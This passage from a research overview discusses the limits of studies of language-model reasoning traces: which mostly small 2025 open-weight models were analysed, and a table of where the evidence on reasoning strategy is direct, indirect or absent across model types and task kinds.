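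Open-weight models don't have this problem, because anyone with enough computing power can run them and collect the full text. Even so, the newest text models in the 28-element study are the Olmo 3 models, from late 2025. The later trace studies rely mostly on Qwen3 and gpt-oss, which also came out in 2025. No comparable analysis of open-weight models released in 2026 appears to exist yet.

Most of the tested models are small and old. Fourteen of the 16 text models have 32 billion parameters or fewer, and one has 70 billion. Only DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion, was near the frontier when it appeared in January 2025. R1 was not part of the comparison with people or the experiment with reasoning guidance, where the benefit depended on a model's ability. Leading models have since become much better at mathematics and programming.

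Better scores don't show whether the newer models have different defaults, because a model can improve by choosing better strategies, by making fewer mistakes with the same strategy, or by knowing more. In the 28-element study, overall accuracy ranges from 35.8% for DeepHermes-3 to 84.0% for DeepSeek-R1, yet the elements rank in much the same order for both. None of the newest models has been through the same analysis, so it isn't known whether they have kept this profile.

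In the table below, "direct" means researchers analysed reasoning text the models wrote themselves. "Indirect" means they had only actions, answers or edited text to analyse.

| Type of model or task | Evidence on strategy | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 and its descendants | Direct | Eleven text models with a shared source |
| Qwen3 and Olmo 3 | Direct | Five text models, independence from R1 not established |
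| gpt-oss | Direct | Other labelling schemes, not the 28 elements |
| Open-weight models released in 2026 | Absent | No comparable trace analysis apparent |
| Current closed models | Indirect | Actions and answers |
| Algorithmic problems and factual recall | Direct | Most of the text collection |
| Diagnosis, troubleshooting and decisions | Direct | 288 text problems |
| Ill-structured problems | Direct | 539 text problems, with dilemmas mainly from two subject areas |
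| Audio problems | Direct | One model |
| Image problems | Indirect | Curated traces refined by other models |
| Coding tasks over many steps | Indirect | Records of actions |
| Other work lasting hours | Absent | No problems of this kind in the labelled collections |
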